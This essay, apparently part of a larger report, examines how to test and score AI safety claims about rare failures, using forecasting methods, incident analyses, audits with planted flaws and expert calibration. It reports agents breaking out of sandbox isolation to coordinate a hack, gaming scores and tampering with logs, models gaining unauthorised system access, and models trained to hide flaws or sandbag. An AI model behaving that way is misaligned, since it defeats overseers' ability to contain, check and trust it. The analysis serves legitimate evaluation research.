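A failure too rare to appear in testing can become routine after release. If a model fails once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding no failures. With ten million conversations a day, users will encounter about ten failures a day, even though the testers truthfully reported seeing none.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures from a small test. Testers usually ask each query once and note whether the answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead measure the chance that a query produces a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. Many queries that look safe after one answer turn out to have a small chance of getting a harmful one. The method has four steps:

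1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, either by asking it many times or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten riskiest queries, and fit a straight line between their scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that are at least as risky.
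4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n* to forecast the riskiest of *n* queries after release, and convert its score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, under which −ln *p* for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

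Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and that the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, or by a third, and it should fall by another third with each further step:

| Queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
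| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

If this pattern holds for all queries, a test that asks 1,000 of them once each has only about a 0.1% chance of producing any harmful answer. With a million queries, the chance is over 70%, because the small risks from each query add up.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This figure rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for a set of 90,000.

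The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Because the probabilities were small, the average absolute error was still below two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries. For safety, that difference may matter more than the average error, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

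The method also worked on a different kind of failure. Jones and colleagues gave a model up to 100,000 sets of instructions for its role, such as health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues warn that these answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

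The largest simulated deployments were only about a thousand times the size of the tests, and their queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking that would have been too expensive. They also did not test what happens when the queries change. Attackers adapt to the model and can invent attacks that the original source of queries would not produce, even rarely. The forecasts are therefore probably more useful for accidental failures than for deliberate misuse.

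The method also makes safety claims easier to score, because it produces forecasts that can turn out to be wrong. Monitoring after release could settle "we expect a failure within the first 100,000 queries" within days, whereas "we found no failures" isn't a prediction. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the riskiest queries during deployment too, and updating the forecast as they arrive.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

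In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain each agent's actions. The agents still coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned channel between July 7 and 13.

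The incident clearly refutes any claim that the sandboxes kept the agents apart, however severe it was. It should count as one failed claim, not 1,200, because the agents all used the same channel.

The agents' behavior also weakens other evidence. They found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. An evaluator who relies on scores and logs to show that nothing went wrong elsewhere now has to argue that the agents did not alter those records.

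Other incidents are harder to assign to a claim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment let them reach the internet. AISI separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. The first three cases refute a claim that the test environment was isolated, but the fourth does not, because AISI had given the model internet access on purpose.

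All four incidents could count against a claim about how the models behave, but which claim depends on what caused them. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems it had described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If that is right, the incidents are weak evidence about whether *unknown* misalignment is very unlikely. They bear more on a separate claim in the August report, that the expected harm from *known* misalignment is low. Because Anthropic made the claims and is also classifying the evidence, an outside reviewer should check the classification. Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR.

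### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026) considered this finding inadequately supported, and its reviewers would probably have disagreed with it if they had seen only the report's own evidence. One problem was that Anthropic had surveyed its staff and counted a missing answer as a "no".

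Yet METR agreed with the conclusion. By its May review, its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. The lack of reports isn't proof, but it is reasonable evidence, since the model had been out for months and many people would have had the chance to notice. A fair scorer would record that the claim about the model had held up so far, even though the argument for it had failed.

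Anthropic said in its August report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

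Suppose the threshold is a factor of two and the best estimate is 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3. The chance that the true factor exceeds two is then about 46%, so neither "below two" nor "above two" summarizes the result well. The choice between them depends on the burden of proof. A company that must declare the threshold crossed once the probability reaches 10% would do so here, but one that may wait until 90% would not. The 10% rule makes more sense for a threshold meant to give early warning.

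METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, gives two verdicts on the August section. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reading the evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

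Most of the METR team thought that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and they attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. These figures describe October, so they can't by themselves refute a claim about July.

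On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The company has settled the question for November, but the claim about July is still disputed.

Outsiders can do little to settle a verdict or claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

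An individual's numerical forecast is easier to score. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR's central estimate is right and measures the same thing, Greenblatt's forecast was too low. But METR would not have been surprised by 1.3, so the forecast is only a probable miss.

### Can AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

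AI models have outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, which led many people to worry that the models could help novices make dangerous organisms. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The models made no significant difference to how many novices completed a core set of tasks.

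The trial is an unusually good way to resolve a claim. The researchers registered their plan in advance, independent adjudicators judged the results, and the statistical analysis was fixed before anyone knew which participants had used AI.

Whether a forecast counts as correct still depends on which outcome we score it against. The AI Digest's respondents underestimated the danger if we use OpenAI's decision to raise its rating for biological and similar weapons, but they may have been right to doubt it if we use the trial. These results are compatible, because a company may raise a rating as a precaution, before anyone has shown that novices benefit.

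The trial was also too small to rule out moderate help. Suppose that 5% of novices would complete the tasks without AI, and that the two groups were about equal in size. The trial would then have an 80% chance of a significant result only if AI raised the figure to about 20%. If AI doubled it to 10%, which would matter a great deal, the chance would be at most about one in five.

It is therefore fair to say that the trial refuted predictions of a very large effect from mid-2025 models on those tasks. Predictions of a small effect remain open, as do predictions about the much stronger models released since.

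A systematic count of such claims would have to record each one when the developer makes it, along with the model version, the stated probability, the deadline and who will decide whether the claim held. Starting from known incidents will turn up mostly refuted claims, because a sandbox makes the news only when it fails.

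## How can more be learned from few cases?

An evaluator can test whether a red team recognises dangerous systems without waiting for a disaster, by building systems with known flaws, mixing them with clean ones and seeing which ones the team flags. Other methods replace rare outcomes with questions that resolve quickly, near misses, measurements of severity or other people's forecasts. Most of these rely on the assumption that a judge who does well on the substitute will also do well on the rare outcomes.

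### Planted flaws

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden flaws, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten suspected flaws each time. It named the right one in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which gave the examined model the openings of many texts to complete.

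Each percentage comes from 896 runs, but runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation were 0.5, they would be equivalent to only about 105 independent runs. A detection rate also depends heavily on the flaws tested, as well as on the assessor. With chat alone, the investigator detected the withholding of information from users who might harm animals in 60 of 64 runs, but detected excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. On the models with the hardest type of training, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two points.

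None of the 56 models was clean, so an investigator lost nothing by suspecting them all. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at AISI that did include clean models. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests. A second team spent 160 person-hours on them and classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two flawed models and flagged all three clean ones, which the first team had designed to look suspicious. After another 80 person-hours with more powerful methods, it had two right. Clearing all five without looking would have given three right. Taylor and colleagues warn that a single team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates.

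Other exercises with people are just as small. In one that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four teams found a hidden objective in a model. The exact 95% interval for that success rate is 19% to 99%, and because all four teams examined the same model, the result is little evidence of how well teams would find other flaws. The teams can't repeat such a test once they know the answer.

Suppose an assessor's true detection rate is 80% of flaws, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of showing that it is above 60%. The evaluator needs 33 flawed systems, and the assessor must find the flaws in at least 25 of them. Comparing this assessor with one who finds 60% also takes 33 flawed systems that both assess, if the better assessor catches everything the other does. If their successes are unrelated, it takes about 70. The evaluator also needs clean systems. The same calculation shows that it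 takes 33 of them to establish that an assessor who correctly clears 80% clears more than 60%.

At the AISI team's initial pace of 32 person-hours per model, investigating 33 flawed and 33 clean models would take about 2,100 hours, more than a year's work for one person. AI investigators make it much more feasible to investigate that many models.

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training may leave traces that help an auditor. Taylor and colleagues point out that models deliberately trained to fool evaluators may be harder to catch than models that went wrong by accident. Results on planted flaws are therefore probably better for comparing two assessors than for showing that either would catch a natural flaw 80% of the time.

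### Cooke's calibration questions

Engineers and scientists have used Roger Cooke's "classical model" since the late 1980s to combine expert judgements about subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanoes. Experts answer about ten test questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, before the analyst trusts them on questions nobody can answer yet. For each test question, an expert gives three estimates: a low one that the expert thinks has a 5% chance of exceeding the true value, a middle one with a 50% chance and a high one with a 95% chance.

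These estimates divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If *p*ₖ is the expected share in range *k* and *s*ₖ is the observed share over *N* questions, the analyst calculates

*T* = 2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ)

The calibration score is the p-value of *T*, roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. Here are three experts who each answered ten questions:

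| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

The analyst multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the product as the expert's weight. Experts below a calibration cut-off get no weight. If the three experts are equally informative and all pass the cut-off, A gets about 300 times as much weight as C.

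Ten questions can separate experts because many are badly overconfident. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time. There is an 83% chance that at least four of ten true values will fall outside those ranges, compared with 1.3% for a calibrated expert. In Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Ten questions would not separate two nearly calibrated experts.

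*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested the method by setting the weights with 80% of each study's calibration questions and scoring the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42. It also reassigned answers at random among the members of each panel and found that the real experts differed far more than chance could explain.

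Critics have found weaker results. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that this kind of test is biased against performance weights. When the analyst leaves out a question that an expert got badly wrong, that expert gets more weight in the prediction for that same question.

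*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes early tests of performance weighting for using the method's own scoring formula and the same questions that had set the weights. Cross-validation fixes only the reuse of questions. In the 49 studies, equal weights did better on calibration alone, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weights scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower, but giving up calibration for narrower ranges is questionable when the main worry is an unexpectedly bad outcome.

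Calibration questions can also be related. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) estimates that the 21, 18 and 20 questions in three studies were equivalent to only about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. In the most extreme simulation, with 100 closely related questions, the usual test rejected 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. Correcting for this made the scores more trustworthy but didn't improve the combined forecasts.

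*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends testing experts with questions from their own field, preferably about the future. For AI risk, an analyst might ask how many hours a named red team will need to break a new model, or what share of 1,000 attacks will get past its filters. The answers would be known within weeks and would expose an overconfident judge, but someone who gives sensible ranges for jailbreak times could still be wrong about catastrophes.

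### Near misses and measurements of severity

Suppose an AI agent escapes its sandbox in one deployment out of 50, and one escape in 20 causes a serious accident. The accident rate is then 1 in 1,000. By the earlier formula, it takes about 24,700 deployments to expose a judge who states double the accident rate, but only about 1,200 to expose one who states double the escape rate.

Counting near misses helps only if the judge is wrong about how often escapes happen. A judge who has the escape rate right but thinks that one escape in ten causes an accident is just as wrong about accidents. Exposing that mistake takes about 470 escapes, or 23,500 deployments, so counting near misses barely reduces the number of deployments needed. Near misses are still useful as warnings, as the eroded seals on early Shuttle flights should have been.

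Recording how bad each outcome was gives more information than recording only whether an event occurred. Suppose severity follows a normal curve and a judge slightly underestimates it in every case. If an event is any case above a severity cut-off *z*, and a share *p* of all cases are events, then one case with measured severity gives about as much information as *p*(1 − *p*)/φ(*z*)² yes-or-no cases, where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off.

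| Share of cases that count as events | Yes-or-no cases worth one measured case |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 88 |

The reduction in cases needed is largest for rare events, but the assumption of a normal curve is also most doubtful for them. If catastrophes have different causes from ordinary incidents, measuring thousands of ordinary incidents could give a false sense of precision.

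Even with measured outcomes, small errors take many cases to detect. In Calleo's simulations with 30 independent questions, Cooke's test detected 54% of experts whose estimates were all off by half a standard deviation, and 96% of those whose ranges were half as wide as they should have been. When the questions were fairly closely related, and the test allowed for this, those figures fell to 26% and 73%.

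### Testing a safety case in parts

A safety case usually rests on several claims, and some of them are much easier to test than the conclusion. Suppose a developer argues that three safeguards each let through fewer than 10% of attacks, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 will get past all three. To have 95% confidence in the 1 in 1,000 figure by testing the whole system, the developer would need about 3,000 attacks without a success. Testing the safeguards separately gives 95% confidence in all three 10% claims at once after 39 failed attacks on each safeguard, or 117 altogether.

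The conclusion still depends on the safeguards failing independently. A better test would try the second safeguard on attacks that have beaten the first, and the third on attacks that have beaten both. Finding those attacks may take thousands of attempts, but a computer can make most of them for little money.

Splitting up claims also produces more forecasts to score, provided the judge assigns a probability to each part in advance. Five claims from one safety case could yield five resolved cases within months, though one mistaken assumption might make several of them fail together.

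Some evidence suggests that splitting a question improves the forecast itself. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI break each of 500 questions into three to five smaller ones. Forecasts that used the answers had a better average Brier score, 0.132 against 0.141 without them. The improvement held in 94.4% of resampled datasets, just short of the 95% needed to pass a one-sided 5% test. The smaller questions also received extra research, mostly done two days later.

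### Letting AI write the questions

The same study used AI agents to get many more resolved cases. Agents at the company FutureSearch drafted about 14,000 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and other agents filtered them for quality and clarity, leaving 1,499, most of which closed by the end of 2025. In January 2026, three copies of an AI agent looked up the answers, and a fourth agent stepped in when they disagreed. About 29% of the questions resolved as yes.

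An expert checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four errors. One was a wrong yes, one was a wrong no, and two were questions that the agents should have cancelled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Checking took 13 minutes per question on average, so resolving all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

With this many independent questions, an analyst could detect a typical error of about six percentage points at even odds. The shared questions weren't fully independent, since 121 were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, but there were still enough to separate Gemini 3 Pro, with a Brier score of 0.134, from GPT-5, with 0.149.

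When events are rare, even a small error rate in recording outcomes can ruin the comparison. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the agents wrongly record 1% of non-events as events. The recorded rate will be about 2%, so a judge who doubles every risk will look well calibrated. Someone can check every recorded event by hand, about 30 out of 1,500 questions. But that won't find events the agents missed, and Bosse and colleagues report that agents have particular trouble with obscure events that never made the news. Many AI incidents are probably like that.

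Another limitation is that the questions were mainly about politics, economics, courts and the weather. AI development appears only as a suggested topic for future question sets.

### Scoring forecasts that will never resolve

Reciprocal scoring doesn't use outcomes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. Someone who expects the other team to work hard and reach a sensible answer should do the same, because their own best estimate is then also their best guess at the other team's. But if everyone expects a lazy answer such as zero, giving that answer earns the same reward. The method therefore needs at least some forecasters whom the others trust to make an effort.

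Karger and colleagues tested this method on 1,284 people and ten questions that resolved within a month, such as the price of oil. They told one group it would be scored against the outcomes, a second that it would be scored against a panel of superforecasters, and a third that it would not be scored. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the groups' medians were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, respectively. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group scored against superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored against outcomes.

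This is encouraging, but ten questions are too few to establish that the two methods are equally good. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also points out that the experiment was closer to proxy scoring. Participants predicted the forecasts of a panel that was trying to predict the outcomes, whereas in reciprocal scoring both teams predict each other's forecasts.

A second study did use two teams, and it shows how the method fails when everyone makes the same mistake. In August 2020, two groups of experienced forecasters predicted how various policies would affect US deaths from covid-19. Their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83, but this agreement didn't reveal that their combined forecast of deaths was far too low. The median forecast for 2021 was 110,212 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

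*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for questions such as the chance of human extinction, where shared errors could be especially dangerous. Suppose one assessor has found a flaw that gives a system a 60% chance of failing but can't share the finding, and everyone else says 1%. Reciprocal scoring rewards that assessor for saying 1% too. The method can encourage people to think carefully and understand their opponents, but it can't show which side is right.

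### Designing a comparison of two assessors

Suppose a developer has an established red team and wants to know whether a more expensive one is better. Planted flaws are the best basis for a test, because every case resolves. The evaluator could write down this plan before either team starts:

1. **Shared cases.** An outside group prepares 70 systems and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to plant a serious flaw. Both teams examine all 70, with the same access and the same number of hours.
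2. **Fixed probabilities.** For each system, each team submits a probability that it has a serious flaw. Nobody can change a forecast afterwards, and the teams get no results until the end, since they could learn what kinds of flaw to expect.
3. **Smallest difference that matters.** The developer will switch only for an improvement of at least 0.08 in average Brier score. This is the gap between a team that is right 80% of the time and says so (0.16) and one that is right 60% of the time and says so (0.24).
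4. **Stopping rule.** A statistician checks the results after 35 systems and stops if the new team's lead is significant at the 0.5% level. Otherwise the test continues to 70 systems and uses a 4.5% level. The two chances of a false positive add up to at most 5%.

The number 70 comes from the same kind of calculation as before. When the first team is wrong, its Brier score rises from 0.04 to 0.64, which gives a variance of 0.6² × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0576. The second team's score varies between 0.16 and 0.36, which gives 0.2² × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0096. If their mistakes are unrelated, the variance of the difference is the sum, 0.0672, and

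*n* ≈ 6.18 × 0.0672/0.08² ≈ 65

The early check raises the number of systems needed to about 68, so 70 leaves a small margin. If the new team really is better by 0.08, the test has about a 23% chance of being able to stop halfway. The evaluator would need about 280 systems to detect half that improvement with the same noise.

The plan should also specify what happens if the new team doesn't win. If the 95% upper bound on its lead is below 0.08, the developer can conclude that any improvement is too small to pay for. If both teams are right 70% of the time, the developer has about an 83% chance of reaching that conclusion. If the upper bound is higher, the test is inconclusive.

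All of this assumes that the cases are independent. If the systems come in groups of five built from the same base model, and score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the 70 systems provide about as much information as 39 independent ones. The evaluator would need about 126 systems to make up for this. At 32 person-hours per system, that is roughly 4,000 hours for each team, compared with 2,240 for the original 70. With a budget for only 28 independent systems, a simple test without the early check could separate a team that is right 90% of the time from someone who says 50% about everything, but could do little more.
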